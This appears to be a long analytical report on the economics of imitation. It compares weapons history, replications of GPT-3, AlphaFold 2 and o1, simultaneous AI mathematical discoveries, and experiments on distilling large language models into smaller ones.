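Materials were only part of the difficulty. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. *Learning to Build the Bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of this as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone cannot pass it on. People acquire it by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

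MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. In a summary of their argument for The Independent, they write that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the difficulty to lie in producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them later would have to do much of the work again.

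The argument from tacit knowledge explains delays in weapons programmes better than it explains failures. Soviet designers had little personal contact with Los Alamos but still rebuilt the missing know-how within four years. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all succeeded. Tacit knowledge is also only one requirement. The others Dennis lists in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* include uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

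Evidence from ordinary industry that tacit knowledge slows imitation is weaker than the theory suggests. Nishimura describes a study by Zander and Kogut of 35 important Swedish innovations. Knowledge that was easy to write down or teach moved faster between parts of the same firm, but they found no significant relation between these qualities and how soon competitors copied the innovation. With only 35 cases, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about treating tacit knowledge as a dependable barrier to imitation.

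### Battleships and stealth fighters

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that imitating the most advanced weapons no longer saves time or money, because weapons have become so much more complex that globalisation and better communications can't offset the added difficulty. They compare two cases. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to HMS Dreadnought, the British ship that had made older battleships obsolete. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite having far better access to information.

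Part of their explanation is that a modern aircraft has to work almost perfectly. They point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They describe China as behind in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software, and cite engine trouble in the J-15, an older type of fighter. A spy who steals the drawings for an engine does not get the skill to make it reliably. Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors in War on the Rocks as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

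Horowitz and Pasandideh replied in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019), and Gilli and Gilli responded. There are at least two reasons to doubt Gilli and Gilli's strongest claim, that imitation saves nothing. It rests on two cases, and a difficult imitation that is still under way looks much like one that has failed. By 2021 China was displaying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines. This doesn't make the J-20 equal to its American rivals, but it suggests that some of what looked like a permanent barrier in 2019 was a long delay. A rival may also not need an equal aircraft if it can build a missile that threatens the airfield. Gilli and Gilli make a good case that stealing plans is not enough, but to show that imitation saves nothing, they would need to compare China's spending with what it would have spent had no stealth fighter ever existed.

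### The four-minute mile

Writers on AI, including Epoch AI, often use the story of Roger Bannister to illustrate feasibility knowledge. In the popular version, everyone believed that running a mile in under four minutes was impossible until Bannister did it on 6 May 1954, and then many other runners did it too. In some versions, twenty-four did so within a year.

After Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954, only one other man, the Australian John Landy, did so that year, according to Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017). Three more did it in a single race in 1955, and the total reached ten within two and a half years. Informed observers had not thought the barrier impossible to break. Two Swedish runners had brought the record down to 4:01.4 by 1945, and by 1954 several men were openly trying to run under four minutes. Bannister hurried partly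 because Landy was so close to doing it too.

Landy's case is the best evidence for the popular story. National Review recounts that he had run under 4:06 nine times without getting below 4:02, and had compared the last two seconds to a brick wall. The month after Bannister's run, Landy finished in 3:57.9. Bannister's example may well have helped, but Landy had also just moved from Australia to Europe, where he expected better conditions, and Bannister had expected him to succeed there. Landy had trained for years before Bannister's race, so the 46 days between the two runs are a lag between independent competitors, and are almost no evidence of how fast a follower can copy.

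### How far these cases resemble AI

Mansfield's regression gives a rough idea of where AI falls among these cases. Copying was cheapest where research made up most of the innovator's spending, and most expensive where the imitator had to repeat some large fixed task. Epoch AI found that final training runs use a minority of research computing, which puts AI towards the cheap end.

An imitator still has to pay for its own final training run, much as it would for a plutonium plant or a clinical trial. Published code costs almost nothing to copy, but the imitator still needs chips, just as readers of the Smyth Report still needed uranium to build a bomb. As final runs get larger, the cost of imitating this part of AI gets closer to what Scherer described for airliners.

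Tacit knowledge probably matters less in AI than in weapons. Training a large model takes craft, but an engineer can try an idea on a small model within days, whereas Soviet designers had to wait years for enough plutonium to test a bomb. Customers also pay for language models that make mistakes every day, while an engine that fails once in a thousand flights is useless to an air force. A slightly worse imitation of a model can therefore still sell, which was rarely true of fighter aircraft.

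The largest difference is that a finished model is a file. Fuchs could pass on a description of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build one. Someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself and needs only enough chips to run it.

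## AI results reproduced after their announcement

When a leader doesn't release its model's weights, followers have to rebuild the result from whatever else is public. AI developers have done this several times. In the best-documented cases, they matched the language model GPT-3, the protein program AlphaFold 2 and the reasoning model o1 with something comparable within months. It is less clear how much the announcements sped them up, because many of the followers were already working on the same problem.

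### GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model, and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The paper described the model's design and the mixture of training text. OpenAI kept the weights private and soon began selling access through an API.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, traces how nine such models spread among organisations. Cottier counts a model as GPT-3-like if its training took at least about as much computing as GPT-3's and it is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every input. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful explicit attempt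 to replicate GPT-3. OPT-175B was about as good as the original.

DeepMind first described Gopher publicly in December 2021, so the lag based on publication dates is nineteen months instead of seven. Gopher is also weak evidence of copying. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's study, developers at first obtained GPT-3-like models mainly through incremental research, making modest changes to designs already used across the field. Replication combined with open publication became the main route only after OPT-175B.

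Meta's project is the better test, since Meta was deliberately following. Cottier (2022), in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, estimated what each project used. The brackets show the range in which Cottier was 90 per cent confident:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
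| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's total computing cost was 0.12 times that of GPT-3, but not all of that saving came from following. The ratio for the final training run alone was almost the same, at 0.14, and knowing that GPT-3 worked could not have made that run cheaper, since Meta still had to train a model of the same size. Cottier attributes the fall in replication cost to chips that delivered more computing per dollar, and to published information and open-source software.

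A rough calculation can separate the effect of OpenAI's example from that of two years of general progress. If the drop in the cost of the final run reflects progress that benefited everyone, dividing the raw ratio of 0.12 by 0.14 leaves about 0.86 for OpenAI's example. Following OpenAI would then have saved Meta only about a seventh of what the project would otherwise have cost at 2022 prices. The true saving may be larger, because some of the published software and know-how that made the final run cheaper came from OpenAI and other leaders. The estimates are also too uncertain to rely on heavily. Combining the low estimate for one model with the high estimate for the other gives a raw ratio anywhere from 0.03 to 0.67, although neither extreme is likely.

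For every dollar of computing on the final run, OpenAI spent about $3 on trials and other preliminary work, and Meta spent about $2.50. These figures give little support to the search model in the section on economic theory, which predicts that a follower saves mostly on experiments. One explanation is that GPT-3 was mostly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already built, so there were few failed directions for Meta to skip. Meta used its remaining trials to get a very large training run to work on its own machines, which it had to do for itself.

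The two projects also took about the same time, 78 and 92 days, so most of the 23-month lag seems to have passed before Meta's project began. The decision to spend the money probably delayed the replication more than the difficulty of the work did. The cost did keep most organisations out. Cottier found that only well-funded companies, and collaborations between companies, universities and governments, had developed models of this kind.

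### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for half a century. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP by a very large margin. In this contest, teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind outlined the main ingredients in a talk at the contest's conference, including a single network that learned directly from the sequences of related proteins and produced the final structure. It did not release a full paper or code until July 2021.

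By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, using the ideas in the talk and its own. Epoch AI says this small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite the limited public information. RoseTTAFold's average score was 80.3, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, so if 100 is a perfect prediction, it fell short by twice as much on average. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took roughly half as much computing as training AlphaFold 2.

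The two programs did not reach the same level, so that half is not an imitation cost ratio. The last ten points might have cost the group more than all the rest, or the group might have been unable to gain them without more information.

Even so, this is better evidence for the value of a hint than the replication of GPT-3. Baker's group had entered the same contest and come second, far behind DeepMind. It had worked on protein structure for decades and was already using neural networks, so it could make use of a hint about as well as anyone. After hearing what DeepMind had done, the group closed much of the gap in about half a year. Its earlier entry provides a rare comparison, since it shows roughly what the group could do without the hint. The group would have improved in those months anyway, though probably not by so much.

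DeepMind then published its method in detail, along with code for running AlphaFold 2. A group led from Columbia University wrote its own training code and produced OpenFold, which matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This suggests that a more detailed description makes a more complete copy possible, although the group also had more time and could check its output against a working original.

### OpenAI's o1

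When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it hinted at the method but gave few details. In November, DeepSeek and Alibaba each released a preview of a reasoning model, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, presented a comparable model the same day.

R1's scores were very close to those of the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of a set of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, against 79.2 per cent for o1. On graduate-level science questions it trailed o1 by about four percentage points.

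The estimates of computing used are much less solid. Epoch AI puts the training of R1 at about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and that of o1 at 4 × 10^25, which would mean R1 took a tenth as much. Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate" and assumes that OpenAI built o1 from its earlier model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little computing.

If both assumptions hold, the tenfold difference mostly reflects the cost of pretraining the two underlying models, before they were trained to reason. It may show that DeepSeek was good at pretraining cheaply, but it provides almost no evidence about the cost of copying o1's reasoning. Estimating that would require comparing what both companies spent on reinforcement learning and failed experiments.

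DeepSeek still had to run those experiments after OpenAI's hint. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes two approaches that the company tried and abandoned. One rewarded the model for each good step of its reasoning as well as for the final answer, and the other searched through possible steps as a chess program searches through moves. Both were popular guesses about how o1 worked. In terms of the search model, OpenAI had revealed that a route to the goal existed and its general direction, but DeepSeek still had to try several routes.

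DeepSeek had published part of the work behind R1, its version of reinforcement learning, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It could therefore have reached R1 without OpenAI's example, perhaps later, though nobody outside the company can say how much later.

### When two teams find the same thing

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal for several scientists to make the same discovery independently. He called such discoveries "multiples", and he and Elinor Barber had studied 264 of them. He argued that once a field has the necessary tools and has noticed a problem, several people are likely to solve it at around the same time. He added that many discoveries credited to one person would have been multiples if other researchers had not stopped work when they heard that someone had beaten them.

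Chance alone produces many independent discoveries of the same thing. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree that holds a thousand apples, each picking one at random. On average, 368 apples are picked by no one, 368 by one man, 184 by two and 80 by three or more. About two fifths of the apples picked are therefore picked by more than one man, even though none of the men can see what the others are doing. The share of discoveries made more than once should be higher when a handful of AI companies try the same few ideas, with similar chips and staff who read the same papers.

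A short lag is consistent with both copying and independent discovery. Ruling out copying requires evidence that the second team had finished, or at least made the decisive step, before the first team revealed anything. Such evidence is rarely public, but some exists for an October 2026 result in theoretical computer science.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting each of n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive number c. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows like n · log log n / √(log n), which for large enough n is smaller than any fixed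 fraction of n. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

Anthropic released its own refutation at most a day after OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, with no human input. The company's researchers then worked with the model on the presentation. OpenAI's announcement may have affected when Anthropic published, but Anthropic already had the algorithm. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, so Anthropic may even have been the leader by the definition used here, despite releasing its result second.

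OpenAI could still have influenced the discovery by showing that a model could solve problems of this difficulty. On 6 October it had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, several of them in theoretical computer science, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The release gave competitors a good reason to try their own models on famous problems. Anthropic's model found the algorithm ten days later. Anthropic may have begun earlier or for other reasons, and its account of the discovery does not mention the October release. If there was an influence, it was limited to feasibility knowledge, because none of the results that Fortnow lists from that release is an algorithm for 3-SAT.

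Imitation is much easier to see in what outsiders did next. By 28 October, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. Computational Complexity recommends starting with O'Donnell's to understand the argument. The same thing had happened with a method for multiplying tables of numbers in OpenAI's 6 October release. Three weeks after that release, Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in full in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. With a complete proof to work from, experts needed days or weeks to rework results that the field had failed to find for decades.

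These reworkings show that the cost of reimplementing a published method (R in the search model) can be tiny. They don't show how much the hint "this hypothesis is false" alone would have helped, since O'Donnell and Kintali could read the entire answer. A mathematical proof is also unusually easy to copy, because it needs no final training run or customers and the reader can check every step. In this case there was no product to copy either. The computer scientist Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

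Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens, or fragments of text, in finding the algorithm. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost $700, so copying the result could save little. The expensive part was building a model capable of the search, and a follower does not get such a model by reading the proof. The full cost of discovery would also have to include failed attempts on other problems.

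In November Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, and OpenAI again released its own proof the same day, a few hours later. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques look similar. That could mean that one company learned from the other, but similar techniques are also what one would expect from two models trained on the same mathematical literature. OpenAI's result was slightly weaker, and if OpenAI had copied Anthropic's paper, it would presumably have copied the stronger bound, so independent discovery is more likely. This conclusion is less certain than the one for 3-SAT, because no dated record of either discovery settles the matter, and a model that can find such a proof could probably rework a published one within hours.

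### Giving AI agents the idea, or making them find it

Researchers can't rerun history to see how imitators would have done without knowing about a discovery, but they can make that comparison with AI agents. They can give one agent a description of an improvement, have an identical agent look for it unaided, and compare the results.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Bingchen Zhao, Despoina Magka, Minqi Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from a public competition to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Over about a year, volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three through a series of records, each building on the code of the one before.

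Each of the benchmark's nineteen tasks covers the step from one record to the next. The agent receives the code of the earlier record and has to make it faster. In some runs it also gets a hint about what the human record-holder changed, written as pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified notation), a plain-text description, or a longer account in the style of a short research paper. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers. If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one was 8, and the agent gets down to 9.2, it has recovered 0.8 of the 2 minutes, or 40 per cent.

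Without a hint, the agents recovered at most about a fifth of the human speed-up. With the most helpful hints, the best agents recovered somewhat less than half. The model, starting code and budget were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the hints. No historical case in this section allows such a clean comparison.

The result also shows that a good description can fall far short of a working copy. The agents knew exactly which change had worked, and often had pseudocode for it, but still missed more than half of the gain, so R was large for them. These 2025 agents were much weaker programmers than current ones, so the shortfall is probably out of date. It is less clear whether a hint is more or less valuable to stronger agents, since they can make better use of a description but are also more likely to find the improvement without one.

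The benchmark holds spending fixed and measures how much the agent achieves, so it does not yield an imitation cost ratio. Getting one would require running the agent without a hint until it matched the agent with one, then comparing what each spent. If the agent needed 200 attempts without the hint and 20 with it, the ratio would be 0.1. If it never caught up without the hint, no amount of extra search would be worth as much as the hint.

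The measured effect is probably an underestimate for two further reasons. The records were public online, so the models may have seen some of the improvements during training, and an agent without a hint may have remembered part of the answer. Every task also came from a step that a human had already completed, so an agent told to make the code faster could safely assume that this was possible. Both groups of agents therefore knew the task was feasible, and the experiment measures only the added value of knowing the method.

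*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could do something harder, which was to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task either.

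The newer models knew of the method, but they were also stronger than the older ones, and either difference could explain their better results. Separating the two effects would require describing the method to GPT-5.6 Sol and seeing how far it got, or testing a newer model whose training data stopped before the method appeared. Even so, the low scores of the two models that did not know of the method show that in 2026, models that could write most of the code for such an experiment were still poor at coming up with the idea, which a follower gets from a leader without having to discover it.

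### Reproductions that nobody writes about

People study GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 as cases of imitation because somebody reproduced them. There is little record of failed attempts, so copying looks cheaper than it is. Suppose a discovery cost the leader $100 million, and ten followers each spend $20 million trying to reproduce it. If three succeed, articles about those three will report a ratio of imitation cost to discovery cost of 0.2. But the ten followers spent $200 million in total, or about $67 million per success, so a company deciding whether to follow should expect a ratio of 0.67.

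Lags have the same problem, because the reported lag is usually that of the fastest follower. Suppose six followers each need 24 months on average, and any that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing each month. The fastest will then take four months on average. The short wait for a rival to o1 may therefore be due as much to the number of companies trying as to how easy o1 was to copy. The fastest follower's lag is the one that matters to a leader worried about losing its advantage, but the typical lag is a better guide for a single company that wants to know how much a hint would help it.

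Leaders' failures usually stay hidden too, which has the opposite effect and makes discovery look cheaper than it is. OpenAI's release of 6 October is an exception. Its AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems OpenAI gave it, according to Computational Complexity. That success rate is one of the few published figures for π, the share of projects that work. If the 372 solved problems came from that list, the list had more than 3,700 entries and the AI failed on over 3,300. A follower who learned only which problems had been solved could skip at least nine attempts in ten. With no training run to pay for, its imitation cost ratio would be 0.1 or less, assuming that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. The figure does not apply directly to model development, because some of the unsolved problems might have been solved with a longer attempt, and famous open problems may be harder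 than the usual ideas for improving a language model.

A successful reproduction shows that the available information was enough for a team of that quality in that time. The talk about AlphaFold 2 was enough for Baker's group to come close to matching it in seven months, and the announcement of o1 was enough for DeepSeek, with the reinforcement learning it had already developed, to match it in four. About a hundred groups had entered the contest that AlphaFold 2 won, and any of them could have used what DeepMind revealed there, but Baker's is the one remembered for coming close that quickly. Without knowing how many of the others tried, we can't tell whether the talk made success likely for a competent group or only possible for the best one.

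## Experiments on training a model with a stronger model's outputs

The teams that rebuilt GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 worked from descriptions. Distillation gives a follower more to work with, because the leader's model supplies training examples. It is also easier to study, since researchers can train the same model with and without those examples and compare the scores.

### Copying the teacher's probabilities

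A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program then picks one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small models to reproduce all of a larger model's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. In their image recognition example, a good model will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The probabilities give the small model information about such similarities that the label "BMW" alone does not.

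Suppose a text begins "She poured a cup of", and only three words can follow:

| | tea | coffee | soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability (p) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Student's probability (q) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Training aims to reduce the student's loss, −Σ p ln q, summed over the three words. Here the loss is −(0.6 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.3), or about 1.02. A perfect copy would still have a loss of about 0.90, because the teacher splits its probability among the three words. Training changes the student's raw score for each word in proportion to p − q, so it raises the scores for "tea" and "coffee" by equal amounts and lowers the score for "soup" by twice as much.

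When the teacher is almost certain, the other probabilities are too small to affect the loss much. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

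### Training on text

An API usually returns only text, not probabilities. In the example above, the follower might see "tea" and train the student as if no other word were possible. This also lowers the student's probability for "coffee", even though the teacher is fairly likely to produce that word. Such errors average out over many samples, because the teacher writes "coffee" three times in ten. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* therefore describes training on sampled text as leading to the same goal as training on full probabilities. However, the follower needs more samples. After a hundred samples of the same blank, its estimate for "tea" would still typically be off by about five percentage points.

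A teacher's outputs carry much more information when they include its reasoning. The answer to a mathematics problem shows little about how to solve the next one, but a reasoning trace thousands of tokens long shows which step to take at each point, including when to check for a mistake. A follower that can check answers can also ask the teacher for several solutions and keep only the correct ones.

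### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on the teacher's outputs makes mistakes the teacher never makes when it works alone, and then has to continue from a point that none of its examples covered. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 per cent at each step, only 13 per cent of its 200-step attempts will avoid one.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher calculates its own probability of writing each token. The penalty for a token is ln q − ln p. In the example, writing "soup" brings a penalty of ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, and writing "tea" brings a small reward of 0.18. The average penalty over everything the student might write is 0.16, and it falls to zero when the two models give the same probabilities. RL also uses the student's own attempts, but gives only one reward for each whole attempt. Thinking Machines Lab compares RL to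 learning chess from wins and losses alone, ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade every move.

This extra information saves a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen team started with an eight-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's examples. The model scored about 55 per cent on AIME, a mathematics contest. RL raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours.

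In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar model's score from 60 to 70 per cent with an estimated 9 to 30 times less computing than ordinary distillation would have needed. The higher figure includes the computing needed for the teacher to write more examples. Both figures are extrapolations, because the laboratory did not train a model on the two million examples it thought ordinary distillation would require. Neither figure includes the computing used to train the teacher.

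*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of three Chinese model families, Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, use on-policy distillation. Using it on a competitor's model is harder, because the follower needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. The follower can calculate these if the teacher's weights are public, but an API that returns only text does not provide them. The follower could instead ask the leader's model to grade each attempt in words, but this gives the student less information than the probabilities would.

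### The same model trained both ways

*DeepSeek-R1* contains the closest thing to a direct comparison of distillation and discovery. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, in two ways.

One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science questions. Each step used 512 attempts, so the model made over five million in all. The other copy had no RL. It trained two or three times over on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. The results, in per cent, were:

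| | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (contest mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B model, distillation only | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL-trained model on every test, and on AIME it closed more than three quarters of the gap between the RL-trained model and R1. Most of its reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1, after the first stage of RL. DeepSeek reports an AIME score of 74.0 for R1 at that stage, which is closer to the distilled model's score than the final R1's is.

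RL can reward a good strategy only after the model has found it, and smaller models find fewer. When DeepSeek tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters early in the project, the models' AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Training on a stronger model's outputs can give a small model strategies it would not have found on its own.

DeepSeek does not report what either 32-billion-parameter run cost, so we can't use this experiment to compare the costs of imitation and discovery. But examples are cheap once a good teacher exists. DeepSeek reports that creating the training examples for R1 took about 5,000 GPU hours, worth $10,000 at rental prices, while the RL run for R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, cost $202,000.

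The comparison may somewhat understate what RL can do. DeepSeek gave the RL model no starting examples, and a better RL method might have done more with the same compute. The distilled model also had advantages that a competitor's would lack. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it could see the full reasoning traces, and it already had the questions and a way to discard wrong answers.

The students almost certainly saw only the teacher's text, although a note from Epoch AI says they had access to its full probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples and does not mention probabilities. The students were also built on Qwen and Llama models, which divide text into tokens differently from DeepSeek's, and that makes matching probabilities awkward. An API that displayed full reasoning traces would therefore have been enough to get these results, and several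 leaders hide or alter the traces for this reason.

DeepSeek trained students of several sizes on the same examples, and the smaller ones did worse:

| Student's parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The loss is small on MATH and very large on AIME, whose problems are harder. The smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored well below it on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that specialised in mathematics, so general-purpose models of that size would probably have done worse.

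A student's size alone does not determine its score. A student built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 per cent on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a later student with only 8 billion parameters scored 86 per cent on the same problems. It had a newer version of R1 as its teacher and a newer Qwen model as its base. Its score was higher than that of the original R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

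### Style without ability

Two years before R1, an influential experiment suggested that this kind of copying hardly worked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers nevertheless rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

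The imitations had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. With more training data they used lists in the same places and took on the same authoritative tone, but they did not get better at factual questions, programming or general knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts that people look up, the scores were:

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
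| After training on general ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After training on 6,000 similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations made both models worse, while a small set of targeted examples closed almost two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning helps it use what it already knows. Training a model to state facts it does not know may just teach it to guess. The researchers expected that imitating ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take an enormous and much more varied set of examples, or a better pretrained model.

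Later developers had both. DeepSeek used nearly thirty times as many tokens as the largest set in the 2023 study, and its student models started from much stronger pretrained models. Its examples also differed in that they showed the reasoning as well as the answer, and DeepSeek had removed wrong answers wherever it could check them. DeepSeek also measured success with tests that have right answers, so a confident tone could not raise a model's score.

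The paper's title now seems too pessimistic, but much of its analysis has held up. Student models still improve most on what their training examples cover and are weak at recalling facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tests that depend on knowledge. Teaching a student model a way of working through problems takes far fewer examples than teaching it everything the teacher knows.

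### Counting the cost of the teacher

Whether distillation is cheap depends on who paid for the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this in pretraining, with students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Their students matched the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary web text. The results fit a formula which in simplified form is:

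student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The second term shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a large student with enough data approaches its teacher's performance. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises g, because a better teacher is harder for the student to copy. Beyond some point, a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

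The cost has three parts: training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training the teacher in the first place. As a rough rule, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. In an invented example, a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens:

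| | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10^21 |
| Running the teacher for the student | 2 × 10^21 |
| Training the teacher | 12 × 10^21 |

For a follower with free use of the teacher's probabilities, the total includes only the first line. Running the teacher itself would raise the total to more than four times that amount, and also training the teacher would raise it to about 24 times.

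Busbridge and colleagues found that if a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to some amount of computing, which is larger for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it always gets a better student by using all its computing to train the student in the ordinary way. Distillation therefore does not make a new capability cheaper to create. A follower benefits because somebody else has already paid for the teacher, and a leader can benefit in the same way by making several small models from one large one.

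These experiments are less informative about copying through an API, because the students were small and learned from the teacher's full probabilities, while an API customer gets text and pays a price that the leader sets. DeepSeek's comparison is more relevant for reasoning, where the alternative to distillation is RL or examples written by people.

But the capacity gap does appear in reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that small students often learn better from shorter traces written by smaller teachers, because the strongest models' traces can be too long and complex for them. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the most capable teacher it tested failed. Success depended on whether the teacher's grades distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026)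 describes runs that stopped improving while the student still differed substantially from its teacher.
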